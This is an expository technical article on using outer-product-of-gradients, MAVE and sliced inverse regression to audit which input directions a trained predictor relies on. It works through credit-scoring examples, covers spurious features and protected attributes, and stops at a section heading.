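# Outer-product-of-gradients dimension reduction as an audit of what a trained predictor depends on

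## What does it mean for a predictor to depend on a direction?

Sufficient dimension reduction is a branch of regression statistics that looks for a few weighted combinations of many input variables that together contain all the information the inputs provide about a response. Statisticians developed its methods to explore data. If two combinations of fifty measurements are enough, an analyst can plot the whole regression. Two of these methods, the outer product of gradients and sliced inverse regression, also work on a trained machine-learning model, where they estimate which combinations of inputs change the model's output. A regulator might therefore use them to audit whether a credit model relies on an applicant's sex, or a hospital might check whether an image classifier relies on the scanner that took the picture.

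The word predictor here means the fitted model under audit, a function f that maps an input vector x with m coordinates to a number. (Statistics texts often use the word for the inputs instead.)

### Directions and gradients in a small credit model

Take a lender that scores applicants on three columns: monthly income x₁ and monthly debt payments x₂, both in thousands of dollars, and the age in years of the applicant's oldest account, x₃. Suppose training has produced the predictor

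f(x) = σ(x₁ − x₂ − 2), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An applicant with income 4 and payments 1 scores σ(1), about 0.73. Raise the income by 1 and the score goes to 0.88. Raise the income and the payments by 1 each and it stays at 0.73. Raise the income by 1 and cut the payments by 1, and it reaches 0.95. Someone who checked the columns one at a time would find that the model uses income and payments and ignores account age. That is correct, but it misses that income and payments matter only through their difference.

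A predictor f depends on a direction, a unit vector v in input space, if moving the input along v can change the output. The credit model depends on (1, −1, 0)/√2 but not on (1, 1, 0)/√2. It also depends on (1, 0, 0) and every other direction that is not perpendicular to (1, −1, 0), so knowing only that f depends on v is not very informative. It is more useful to know which directions f does not depend on. If f is constant along v and along w, it is constant along any combination of the two, so these directions fill a linear subspace. The output depends only on the input's component in the perpendicular subspace, which we call the used subspace. For the credit model, the used subspace is a single line.

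The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at x, one for each coordinate. For the applicant above, it is about (0.20, −0.20, 0). The slope along any direction v is the dot product of the gradient with v, which is 0.28 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and zero along (1, 1, 0)/√2. For other applicants, the gradient has a different length, shorter where the score is close to 0 or 1, but it always lies on the same line. The outer product of gradients uses this regularity by averaging the gradient times its transpose over many inputs, which gives the OPG matrix M.

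Functions of this kind are called ridge functions, which Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017) define in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* as functions of the form f(x) = g(Aᵀx), where A is a matrix with m rows and fewer than m columns. In the credit model, A is the single column (1, −1, 0) and g(t) is σ(t − 2). If w is perpendicular to the columns of A, then Aᵀ(x + w) = Aᵀx, so moving along w does not change the output. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = A∇g(Aᵀx), so every gradient is a combination of A's columns. Glaws and colleagues point out that the nodes of a neural network have the same form. A plain feed-forward network with fewer units in its first layer than it has inputs is therefore a ridge function. Exact ridge structure is otherwise rare, and real functions more often vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest.

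The direction also depends on the units of the inputs. If the lender records payments in hundreds of dollars, the same model computes x₁ − x₂/10, and the direction changes from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −0.1, 0) even though every applicant's score stays the same. In general, replacing the inputs x with z = Bx + b, where B is invertible, changes the span of A to the span of B⁻ᵀA. Comparing the sizes of slopes along different directions makes little sense until the scale is fixed, so statisticians usually standardise the inputs first, to mean zero and identity covariance.

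### Two subspaces for noisy data

Classical theory starts from data rather than a function. The data are pairs (X, Y), and the same X can occur with different values of Y. For example, two loan applicants with identical files can borrow the same sum, and only one defaults. A dimension reduction subspace is the column span of a matrix A for which Y is independent of X given AᵀX. Once the analyst knows the linear combinations AᵀX, the rest of X adds no information about Y. The central subspace is the smallest such subspace.

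Often only the average response is of interest. For that case, Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, introduced the central mean subspace. It is the smallest subspace whose combinations of inputs determine the regression function E[Y given X = x], the average response at each input. The mean is one feature of a distribution, so the central mean subspace lies inside the central subspace. It can be strictly smaller, and Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025), in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*, give the standard pattern, in which one combination of inputs shifts the mean and another changes the spread.

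In lending it could look like this. Let Y be the profit on a loan, X₁ the applicant's spare monthly income, and X₂ the share of income from irregular work, between 0 and 1. Suppose

Y = X₁ + (1 + X₂)ε,

where ε is standard normal noise independent of the inputs. The average profit is X₁ whatever the value of X₂, so the central mean subspace is the line along X₁. But the standard deviation of the profit rises from 1 to 2 as X₂ goes from 0 to 1, and the central subspace is the whole plane. The difference has practical weight. For an applicant with X₁ = 1, the chance that the lender loses money is 16% with regular income and 31% with irregular income, at the same average profit.

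A model trained on these data to predict average profit has no reason to use X₂, but a model trained to predict whether the loan loses money does. Cook and Li state the general result that transforming the response can change the central mean subspace but can never take it outside the central subspace. So one has to specify what the model should predict before asking which directions the data support. The two subspaces coincide when the inputs affect the response only through its mean. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) singles out one such case, where the error Y − E[Y given X] is independent of the inputs.

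Neither subspace is guaranteed to exist. Suppose a dataset contains monthly income and annual income, and annual income is always exactly twelve times monthly income. Either column alone is enough, so the span of each is a dimension reduction subspace. Their intersection contains only the zero vector, so it is not one. The usual condition that guarantees existence is that the inputs have a density with convex support, which rules out exact copies. *Test function* (2011) proves that a considerably weaker condition is sufficient. Near-copies satisfy the condition but still cause trouble, because a finite sample may hardly distinguish them.

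### From noisy data to a fixed function

An auditor with access to the predictor can change monthly income while holding annual income fixed and see what comes out, which no data set allows. A trained predictor with frozen weights and no random sampling in its output is a deterministic function f. The classical set-up therefore doesn't apply, because the pairs (x, f(x)) all lie on the graph of f and have no joint density.

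Glaws and colleagues encountered this problem in computer simulations of physical systems, where researchers were already using statisticians' methods without a clear account of what those methods estimated. Their theorem provides that account. Let x be a random input, y = f(x) for a measurable function f, and A a constant matrix. Then y is independent of x given Aᵀx if and only if y = g(Aᵀx) for some measurable function g.

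If y = g(Aᵀx), then fixing Aᵀx makes y constant. A constant is independent of everything, so y is independent of x given Aᵀx. Conversely, suppose y is independent of x given Aᵀx. Because y is a function of x, it is also independent of itself given Aᵀx. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Aᵀx determines y.

The audit rests on applying the central subspace to a fixed predictor, where it describes the shape of a function rather than information about an uncertain response. Because f(x) has no spread around its average at a given x, the central subspace and the central mean subspace are the same, and the only randomness comes from the inputs the auditor draws. The auditor can also ensure that the central subspace exists by drawing inputs from a Gaussian or uniformly from a box, since both satisfy the convexity condition. Analysts can seldom verify that condition for observed data.

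That choice has a price. The equality y = g(Aᵀx) holds with probability one under the distribution of x, so it constrains f only where inputs actually fall. Glaws and colleagues illustrate this with a function in two pieces:

f(x) = (aᵀx)² if every coordinate of x is positive, and f(x) = (bᵀx)² otherwise,

where a and b point in different directions. Take two inputs, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). If the auditor draws inputs uniformly from the unit square, only the first piece ever comes into play, and the central subspace is the line along a. If the auditor draws from a Gaussian over the whole plane, both pieces do, and the central subspace is the plane. The predictor is the same in both cases. Read the inputs as standardised columns of a credit file, so that positive means above average: an audit restricted to applicants who are above average on both columns would find no use of the second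 column at all.

The audit distribution is the distribution of inputs on which the auditor evaluates the predictor. The finding "f does not use v" is incomplete unless the auditor states this distribution, because past applicants, next year's applicants and a wide Gaussian are all defensible choices and can give different answers.

With three or more inputs and a distribution over the whole space, the span of a and b is too small to be this example's central subspace, because the switch between the pieces depends on the sign of every coordinate. Glaws and colleagues, however, state that the span is the central subspace for any number of inputs. Let a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0). The input (1, 2, 1) gives 1 and the input (1, 2, −1) gives 4, so the output depends on the third coordinate. The slope in that coordinate is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so an average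 of gradients would miss this dependence.

A distribution that covers the whole input space can still give some regions very little probability. With ten independent Gaussian inputs centred at zero, the probability that all ten are positive is 1 in 1,024. A sample of 500 inputs has about a 61% chance of containing no such case, in which event the auditor would see no trace of a.

### Spurious features, protected attributes and proxies

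Calling one direction worse than another requires a judgement from outside the mathematics. Two kinds of judgement matter most.

A spurious feature is an input pattern that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, but not in deployment, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks. The core coordinates therefore span a dimension reduction subspace in deployment but not in training, where the data do support using the spurious feature.

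Other definitions are causal. *DDB* (2025) defines core features as those that causally determine the correct label. Its example is the task of telling blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature, but sex and hair length also correlate with the label because most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a non-causal correlation can still be stable and useful. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation will still hold next year. The tide is therefore spurious under the causal definition but need not be under the deployment definition.

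Relying on a spurious feature can also help a predictor. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures this reliance by replacing the core part of a picture, such as a boat, with the core part of an unrelated picture, such as a truck, while keeping the original spurious part. It then measures how much the model's output still varies with the original label. The paper proves a trade-off between this quantity and the test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a predictor is free of such reliance.

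A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a decision should not, or legally may not, be based. For American lending, Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lists these characteristics. The CFPB's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose* names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The regulation applies to credit scoring systems as well as to a loan officer's judgement. An attribute can be both spurious and protected, as in the CelebA case. But a scanner's label in a medical image is spurious without being protected, and age can be protected even where it predicts repayment reliably.

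A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode may about race. It can also be a direction, a combination of columns that each carry only a little of that information. The legal definition is narrower. Under the text the CFPB now publishes, neutral criteria count as prohibited proxies only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on a protected basis, which cannot be determined from f alone.

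### Data, model and people

Three questions apply to anything such an audit might report, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The question of what the data support concerns the central subspace or the central mean subspace of the records, and an analyst can study it without any model. The answer can be indeterminate, as with the two income columns, where nothing in the records favors one over the other.

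An auditor determines what the model computes by querying or differentiating the predictor f over a stated audit distribution. The predictor only approximates the regression function. Two models trained on the duplicated income columns could each put all their weight on a different column and still agree on every applicant in the file. A model can also ignore a direction that the data support, or depend on one only because it fit noise.

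Whom a predictor's decisions affect depends as much on the population as on the predictor. In the credit example, a lender that approves scores above 0.5 approves applicants with spare income above 2. If spare income is normally distributed around 3 in one group and around 2 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the lender approves 84% of the first group and 50% of the second, even though the model has no column for group membership. In a town where both groups have the same distribution of spare income, the gap disappears with f unchanged.

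American law long treated the second and third of these as separate grounds for a complaint. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender could be liable for a policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever the policy took into account. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page records that a final rule of April 2026 removed this "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. If the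 rule stands, federal credit law will depend more on what a model takes into account and what its makers intended, and an unequal approval rate alone will no longer be enough to make a lender justify its policy under that Act.

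## How does the outer product of gradients find the directions?

The outer product of gradients measures a function's slopes at many inputs and finds the used subspace by ruling out the directions along which the slope is always zero. The algebra is short when the function is known. Most of the literature deals with the harder case where a statistician has only noisy data and must estimate the slopes first.

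### The identity behind the method

For a ridge function f(x) = g(Aᵀx) with a smooth g, every gradient has the form A∇g(Aᵀx), so the OPG matrix over the audit distribution is

M = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ] = A E[∇g(Aᵀx)∇g(Aᵀx)ᵀ] Aᵀ.

If w is perpendicular to every column of A, then Aᵀw = 0 and so Mw = 0. The column span of M therefore lies inside the column span of A. With exact gradients, this means that f depends on every direction the method finds.

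For a unit vector v,

vᵀMv = E[(vᵀ∇f(x))²],

and vᵀ∇f(x) is the slope of f along v. So vᵀMv is the mean squared slope along v, the reading that Trivedi, Wang and colleagues, in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, build on. A mean of squares is zero only if every square is zero, apart from inputs with total probability zero. If vᵀMv = 0, the slope along v vanishes almost everywhere on the audit distribution.

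The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular unit directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The first eigenvector is the direction with the largest mean squared slope. In the credit model, every gradient is a positive multiple of (1, −1, 0), so M has one nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector (1, −1, 0)/√2.

Yuan and colleagues argue by contradiction that M cannot leave out a direction that f uses. Suppose v lies in the used subspace but vᵀMv = 0. Then the slope of f along v is zero almost everywhere. If that makes f constant along v, the output depends only on the component of x perpendicular to v, so a smaller subspace would be enough. This contradicts the definition of the used subspace as the smallest possible.

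Zero slope implies that f is constant only under two conditions. The first is that f has no jumps. The two-piece function in the previous section violated this condition, and so does a decision tree, which is constant on boxes and jumps between them. A tree's M is therefore zero whichever columns it splits on. Kinks are allowed, because a continuous network with kinks still changes only where its slope is nonzero.

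The other condition is that the inputs fill an open convex region. Soale (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects*, proves that M then recovers the whole subspace, and that without this condition the span of M may be only part of it. Suppose an audit sample contains small loans, with x₁ between 0 and 1, and large loans, with x₁ between 2 and 3. The function f is 0 for all the small loans, 1 for all the large ones, and rises smoothly in the gap. Every gradient in the sample is zero, so M is zero, even though the loan's size determines the output. A connected region can also fail if it is shaped like the letter U, because f can take different values at the same height in the two arms. In a convex region, the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the region, and if f has zero slope along that line, the outputs at its two ends are equal.

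### Why averaging the gradients is not enough

A simpler idea would be to average the gradients themselves. Let

f(x) = x₁ + x₂²/2,

with three independent standard normal inputs. The gradient is (1, x₂, 0). Since x₂ averages zero, the mean gradient is (1, 0, 0), and an auditor who looked only at that would conclude that f ignores x₂. The slope along x₂ is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, and the two sides cancel.

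Squares do not cancel. The outer product of the gradient with itself has rows (1, x₂, 0), (x₂, x₂², 0) and (0, 0, 0). The average of x₂ is 0 and the average of x₂² is 1, so

M = diag(1, 1, 0).

The mean squared slope is 1 along x₁, 1 along x₂ and 0 along x₃. M therefore finds both directions the predictor uses and leaves out the third.

In general, M equals the covariance matrix of the gradient plus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. Here the covariance is diag(0, 1, 0) and the outer product is diag(1, 0, 0). The mean gradient is a single vector, so it can reveal at most one direction. Any other directions the function uses must come from how the gradient varies across inputs.

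If the audit distribution centres x₂ at 1 instead of 0, the mean gradient becomes (1, 1, 0), which reflects some use of x₂ but still gives only one line in the plane. The top left block of M becomes the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, so M still recovers the whole plane. Its leading eigenvector is now about (0.53, 0.85, 0), a mix of x₁ and x₂. When the inputs are centred at zero, the two eigenvalues are equal, and any two perpendicular vectors in the plane can serve as the eigenvectors. The subspace is uniquely determined in both cases, but a single eigenvector may not be, and one that mixes two inputs need not correspond to anything in the model's construction.

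### Estimating the slopes from data

In regression, the gradient of interest is that of the regression function μ, which we can't observe. Early methods avoided estimating this gradient at each point. Brillinger showed in 1982 that when the inputs are standard normal and μ depends on a single direction, the average of Y times x points along that direction. This follows from Stein's lemma, which uses integration by parts to show that E[Yx] equals the mean gradient of μ. For the example above, E[(x₁ + x₂²/2)x] is (1, 0, 0). In 1989 Härdle and Stoker extended average derivatives to inputs with other distributions. Their formula replaces x with −∇p(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the inputs. For a standard normal, the two are identical.

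These estimators rely on the mean gradient, so they miss any direction in which the slopes average to zero. In 1993, Samarov instead averaged products of slopes, and these averages make up M. This requires estimating the slope at each point, which is difficult with many inputs because little data lies near any point.

The standard way to get a slope is a local linear fit. For each observation Xᵢ, the analyst fits a plane to the responses nearby by choosing a height c and a slope vector b to minimise

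Σⱼ [Yⱼ − c − bᵀ(Xⱼ − Xᵢ)]² K(‖Xⱼ − Xᵢ‖²/h²),

where the weight K falls to zero outside a window of radius h. The fitted b estimates ∇μ(Xᵢ). A plane over m inputs has m + 1 coefficients, so the window must contain at least that many observations. As Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001), in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, point out, this forces h to be of order n^(−1/m) or larger. With 1,000 observations of ten inputs, that figure is 0.5. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a "local" window reaches halfway across the data, and a million observations only bring it down to 0.25.

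Moving along an unused direction does not change μ, so observations far away in that direction are as good as near ones. Their remedy therefore starts with round windows to get a rough estimate of the used directions. It then narrows every window along those directions, lengthens it along the others, and fits the planes again. Narrowing the windows reduces the blur where μ varies, and lengthening them keeps enough observations inside. The settings Hristache and colleagues chose for their simulations imply about fourteen such rounds for 1,000 observations.

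Hristache and colleagues also replace M with something easier to estimate. They multiply the gradient by several fixed test functions, such as 1, each coordinate and each product of two coordinates, and average each result separately. Every average lies in the used subspace. In the example, the test function 1 gives (1, 0, 0) and the test function x₂ gives E[x₂(1, x₂, 0)] = (0, 1, 0), which is the missing direction. With enough test functions, the averages span the whole subspace, but the analyst has to choose the functions without knowing μ.

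The two best-known estimators come from *An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, 2002). The first, which statisticians usually call OPG, takes the noisy local slopes, which can point in any direction, averages their outer products and keeps the leading eigenvectors. The second, minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), fits all the local planes together, requires every slope to be a combination of the same k directions, and chooses the directions that minimize the total squared error.

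MAVE's optimisation splits into two easy least-squares problems. A program finds the planes by weighted least squares while holding the directions fixed, then finds the directions by least squares while holding the planes fixed. It repeats these steps until the answer stops changing, often starting from an OPG estimate.

Loan defaults are yes-or-no outcomes, so a plane is a poor local model for them. In *Nearest-neighbor LASSO logistic regression for the gradient*, Ahmad, Portier and Stupfler (2024) instead fit a logistic curve to each point's nearest neighbours, with a penalty that sets many slopes to exactly zero, and then average the outer products as usual. The penalty lets them handle several dozen inputs with 1,000 observations, where unpenalised local fits become unstable.

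### Directions that leave the average unchanged

All the estimators so far target the central mean subspace. In the loan example Y = X₁ + (1 + X₂)ε, they would miss X₂ even with unlimited data, because it changes only the risk.

Five years after MAVE, Xia published a density-based version in *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions*. It turns the whole distribution of Y into a collection of averages. For a fixed value y, it replaces each response with a narrow bump function, which is large if Y is close to y and zero otherwise. The average of the bump at a given x approximates the density of Y at y for that x. If a direction affects any feature of the distribution, it must change this density at some y. In the loan example, the density of the profit at its mean is 0.40 when X₂ = 0 and 0.20 when X₂ = 1, so the slope along X₂ is no longer zero.

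The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Standardise the inputs and the response, and start with round windows.
2. For every pair of an observed input Xⱼ and an observed response Yₖ, fit a local plane around Xⱼ to the bumps centred at Yₖ, and keep the slope.
3. Average the outer products of these slopes, leaving out points with too few neighbours.
4. Reshape the windows with the resulting matrix and repeat from step 2 until it settles. The leading eigenvectors are the estimated directions.

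Xia tested this on simulated data with ten inputs, where one direction moves the mean and another changes only the spread. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to 1 for one that misses some direction completely. With a linear mean and 400 observations, the average error was 0.68 for the mean-based MAVE, 0.24 for the density-based OPG, and 0.18 for a density-based MAVE. The mean-based method's error was 0.85 with 100 observations, so quadrupling the sample helped it only a little. But in another simulation, where all the directions acted through the mean, the mean-based method was the most accurate, and Xia recommends it for that case.

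Xia applied the method to data on 406 cars, with fuel economy as the response and, as inputs, six technical measurements and two 0/1 columns for American and European origin. The four largest eigenvalues were 21.2, 1.6, 0.28 and 0.24, so Xia kept two directions. The first combined weight, horsepower, engine size and model year in the way one would expect. The second was mostly the American-origin column, with a coefficient of −0.88. This is close to what an auditor looking for a protected attribute would want to see, though it describes the cars and not a trained model. The 0/1 columns also fall outside the theory, which assumes continuous inputs. Many protected attributes are discrete, and Xia notes that the algorithm's search for a starting estimate fails with discrete inputs.

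The gradients can also be taken of the conditional mode, the most likely value of Y given X, instead of the mean. Li, Ding and Gao (2024), in *A Local Modal Outer-Product-Gradient Estimator for Dimension Reduction*, consider responses of the form m₁(β₁ᵀX) + m₂(β₂ᵀX)ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 but mode 1. The conditional mean is m₁ alone, while the conditional mode is m₁ + m₂, so gradients of the mode reveal both directions. This depends on skewed noise. If the noise is symmetric around a single peak at zero, the mode equals the mean and its gradients miss the second direction.

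Recent work by Soale extends the method to regressions on ordinary columns together with an object such as a brain image or a curve. The procedure condenses the object into a few coordinates, fits local planes in the columns and those coordinates, and averages the outer products of the columns' slopes only. The result describes what the columns contribute when the object stays fixed, which can differ from what they contribute alone. For example, let Z be the object's coordinate, with Z = X₂ + η and Y = X₁ + Z + ε, and all the noise independent. The best direction is X₁ + X₂ when Z is left out, because X₂ predicts Z, but X₁ alone when Z is included.

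### When the model is in hand

An auditor who has the predictor can skip most of this procedure. The function of interest is f itself, and its values have no noise, so the density-based version is also unnecessary. Automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients while a neural network trains, applies the chain rule to each arithmetic step of f. It returns all m slopes at an input, exact up to rounding, using a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate f once. The auditor draws n inputs from the audit distribution, computes the gradient at each and averages the outer products.

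If the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, finite differences will do. The slope in coordinate i is approximately

[f(x + teᵢ) − f(x − teᵢ)]/2t

for a small step t, where eᵢ is the unit vector of that coordinate. This takes two queries per column, so 1,000 applicants with 50 columns require 100,000 queries.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the same formula to a function they had first fitted to data, and they analyzed two sources of error separately. The first is averaging over n inputs instead of the whole distribution. The second is error in the gradients, which comes from noise in the responses, blur from the smoothing window and the size of the step t. Automatic differentiation of a fixed f removes the gradient error and leaves only the averaging error.

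That is a large saving, because the gradient error is the part that suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Their bound for it contains the factor n·hᵐ, roughly the number of observations in a window, which collapses as m grows. The averaging error is far milder. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

(6R²/√n)(√ln m + √ln(1/δ)),

where R is the greatest length of any gradient. For 50 columns, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence an error below a tenth of R² once the auditor has about 50,000 inputs. For 5,000 columns, the figure rises only to about 78,000. These are worst-case numbers, and the inputs need no labels, since outcomes play no part in the calculation.

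Finding the subspace can require far fewer gradients than estimating M. In the example x₁ + x₂²/2, the gradients at two inputs with different values of x₂ span the plane, and the third coordinate of every gradient is exactly zero. If the slopes were estimated from noisy data, the third eigenvalue would be positive in every sample, and the analyst would have to decide whether it is small enough to ignore. Even with exact gradients, the eigenvalues and individual eigenvectors still have sampling error.

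The experiments by Trivedi and colleagues also show what the full matrix adds to a list of column importances. They generated a response from 50 inputs whose influence fell steadily from the first to the last, then rotated the inputs at random, so that each new column mixed all the old ones. Weighting each column by its own average slope recovered the pattern of influence much less well after the rotation than before it. The outer-product matrix did about equally well both times, which matters for an audit because a proxy spread thinly over many columns resembles the rotated case.

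### Assumptions and rates

Among methods that estimate the directions from data, faster convergence comes with stronger assumptions. An error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) halves when the sample grows fourfold. With Xia's default windows and ten used directions, the proven error rate of the density-based OPG is about n^(−0.21), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 28 times as many observations.

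The following table draws on Yuan and colleagues' table of the main methods and adds the case of a known f. It also includes a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2017, which averages second derivatives where the others use slopes. This method can also miss a direction. For the function z³ with z centred at zero, the second derivative 6z averages zero, just as the slope of z² does.

| Method | Main assumptions | Error rate | Directions found |
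|---|---|---|---|
| Brillinger's average derivative | Gaussian inputs, one used direction | n^(−1/2) | One, if the mean slope is not zero |
| Hristache and colleagues | Smooth regression function | n^(−1/2) for up to three directions | All that affect the mean |
| MAVE | Smooth regression function | Slower as the number of directions grows | All that affect the mean |
| Averaged second derivatives | Known input density, average second-derivative matrix of full rank | n^(−1/2) | All that affect the mean |
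| Sliced inverse regression | Conditions linking the input distribution to the unknown directions | n^(−1/2) | Sometimes only some |
| Smoothed outer product | Known input density, smooth regression function | n^(−1/2) | All that affect the mean |
| Exact gradients of a known f | Access to f, no jumps, convex support | n^(−1/2) in the number of audited inputs | All that f uses on the audit distribution |

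The entry for MAVE somewhat understates what its family of methods can do. Xia proves the n^(−1/2) rate for the density-based OPG and MAVE with up to three directions, given suitable window sizes, and expects that fitting higher-order local curves would extend the rate to any number of directions. Xia also finds that such fits complicate the computation and bring little improvement in samples of realistic size.

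### Smoothing the gradient

The smoothed estimator that Yuan and colleagues propose reaches the fast rate with any number of directions. It replaces the gradient at a point θ by its average over a Gaussian cloud around θ with standard deviation h. For a Gaussian Z centred at θ, Stein's lemma gives

E[μ(Z)(Z − θ)] = h² E[∇μ(Z)].

The left side contains no derivatives. One can therefore get the smoothed gradient by averaging responses multiplied by displacements, without fitting any planes.

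The method weights each observation by the Gaussian density around θ divided by the input density p, because real observations do not come from that Gaussian. It therefore needs to know p, which Yuan and colleagues suggest estimating from additional unlabelled inputs if it is unknown. The estimator draws centres θ at random and computes two smoothed gradients at each, from separate halves of that centre's data. It multiplies one gradient by the transpose of the other, symmetrises the product, and averages over the centres. The errors in the two gradient estimates are independent, so they average out, but multiplying a single estimate by itself would add its noise to the matrix.

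Smoothed gradients still lie in the used subspace, and Yuan and colleagues prove that the outer products of these gradients recover all of it. But smoothing can weaken a direction considerably. In the example x₁ + x₂²/2, the smoothed gradient at θ is (1, θ₂, 0), so the matrix becomes diag(1, s², 0), where s is the standard deviation of the centres. The centres have to stay close together to keep the weights under control, so s² is small. With h = 1 and the recommended setting, it is 0.02 for three inputs and about 0.001 for a hundred. Smoothing therefore reduces the eigenvalue for x₂ from 1 to a value that sampling noise can easily hide.

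That weakening accounts for much of the constant in front of the rate. For standard normal inputs and a polynomial regression function of degree r, the error bound is proportional to mʳ·n^(−1/2), where m is the number of inputs (written d in the paper). Keeping the bound fixed therefore requires a sample size proportional to m^(2r). For a quadratic function, going from 10 inputs to 20 multiplies the required sample by 16, and going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use for images with thousands of pixels, despite its n^(−1/2) rate. Methods that use the responses only through averages of Y times a function of x cannot avoid some growth of this sort, although the known lower limit on their sample size, of order m^(r/2), is much smaller. For some polynomial models, methods outside that class can succeed with a sample size proportional to m.

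The choice of h matters too. In simulations with ten standard normal inputs and three used directions, the estimator worked best with h near 1, which is the standard deviation of the data, and worse at 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. The theory requires h below about 1.12 in this setting, because wider clouds give a few extreme observations very large weights. With heavy-tailed Cauchy inputs, the choice of h made less difference.

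The method requires a known input density, which an auditor with query access can supply by drawing Z from the Gaussian around θ. The auditor then submits each Z to the model and averages f(Z)(Z − θ)/h², without weights. The proofs by Yuan and colleagues assume a differentiable function, but this average equals the slope of the smoothed function for any bounded f, including one with jumps. For example, a rule that outputs 1 if income exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise has an exact gradient of zero on both sides of the threshold, but its smoothed slope at the threshold is 0.80 for h = 0.5. Smoothing can therefore reveal columns that a decision tree uses but exact gradients miss. However, the slopes are those of a smoothed version of the model, and they are computed partly from applicants who may not resemble anyone in the audit distribution.

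## How does sliced inverse regression work without gradients, and what does it miss?

Some auditors have only a file of inputs and the model's outputs for them, so they can neither differentiate the model nor query it. The outputs may also be too coarse for finite differences. If a lender's system returns a letter grade, a small change in one column usually leaves the grade unchanged, so the finite difference is zero. Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, needs only one output per input and uses only the order of the outputs.

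Ordinary regression estimates the output at each input, which is hard when inputs have many coordinates. Inverse regression estimates the average input at each output. Since the output is a single number, this replaces one regression on all m input coordinates with m regressions, one for each coordinate, that use the output as their only predictor.

### Averaging the inputs in each slice

Given N inputs and their outputs, SIR proceeds as follows:

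1. Standardise the inputs to mean zero and identity covariance.
2. Sort the inputs by output and cut the list into R slices of about equal size.
3. Average the standardised inputs in each slice r, which gives a slice mean μᵣ.
4. Compute the weighted covariance matrix of the slice means, C = Σᵣ (Nᵣ/N) μᵣμᵣᵀ, where Nᵣ is the number of inputs in slice r.
5. Keep the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues and convert them back to the original units.

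Suppose the three inputs to the credit model σ(x₁ − x₂ − 2) are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation for income and payments. With two slices, standardised income, payments and account age average (0.56, −0.56, 0) in the upper half of the scores and (−0.56, 0.56, 0) in the lower half. The matrix C has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.64, and its eigenvector is (1, −1, 0)/√2, the direction the model uses.

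An eigenvalue of C is the share of the inputs' variance along its eigenvector that lies between slices, so it runs from 0 to 1. Using ten slices raises the eigenvalue of 0.64 to 0.96. The eigenvalues of the OPG matrix instead measure how steeply the output changes. Doubling every score therefore multiplies the OPG matrix by four, but leaves the slices, and so C, unchanged.

SIR also works on decision trees, where exact gradients fail because they are zero almost everywhere. If a tree approves applicants with above-average income and refuses the rest, and incomes are normally distributed, the average standardised income is 0.80 among approved applicants and −0.80 among refused ones. SIR uses this difference to detect that the tree depends on income.

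Standardising matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose f(x) = x₁, and a second column, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If both columns have variance 1, the raw slice means are multiples of (1, 0.9), which suggests that the model uses both. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix turns (1, 0.9) into (1, 0). SIR can therefore distinguish a column the model uses from one that is only correlated with it, provided the relation between the two is linear.

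R slices can reveal at most R − 1 directions, because the slice means, weighted by slice size, add up to zero. An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals can therefore find at most one direction. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2018) gives an example with noisy data in which two slices reveal nothing. The response has mean zero and the inputs affect only its spread. Cutting the response at zero makes both slices equally likely for every input, so the slices carry no information about the inputs. Once there are enough slices to avoid these problems, their number makes little difference in practice, as long as each slice contains enough inputs for a reliable average.

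### Why the shape of the input distribution matters

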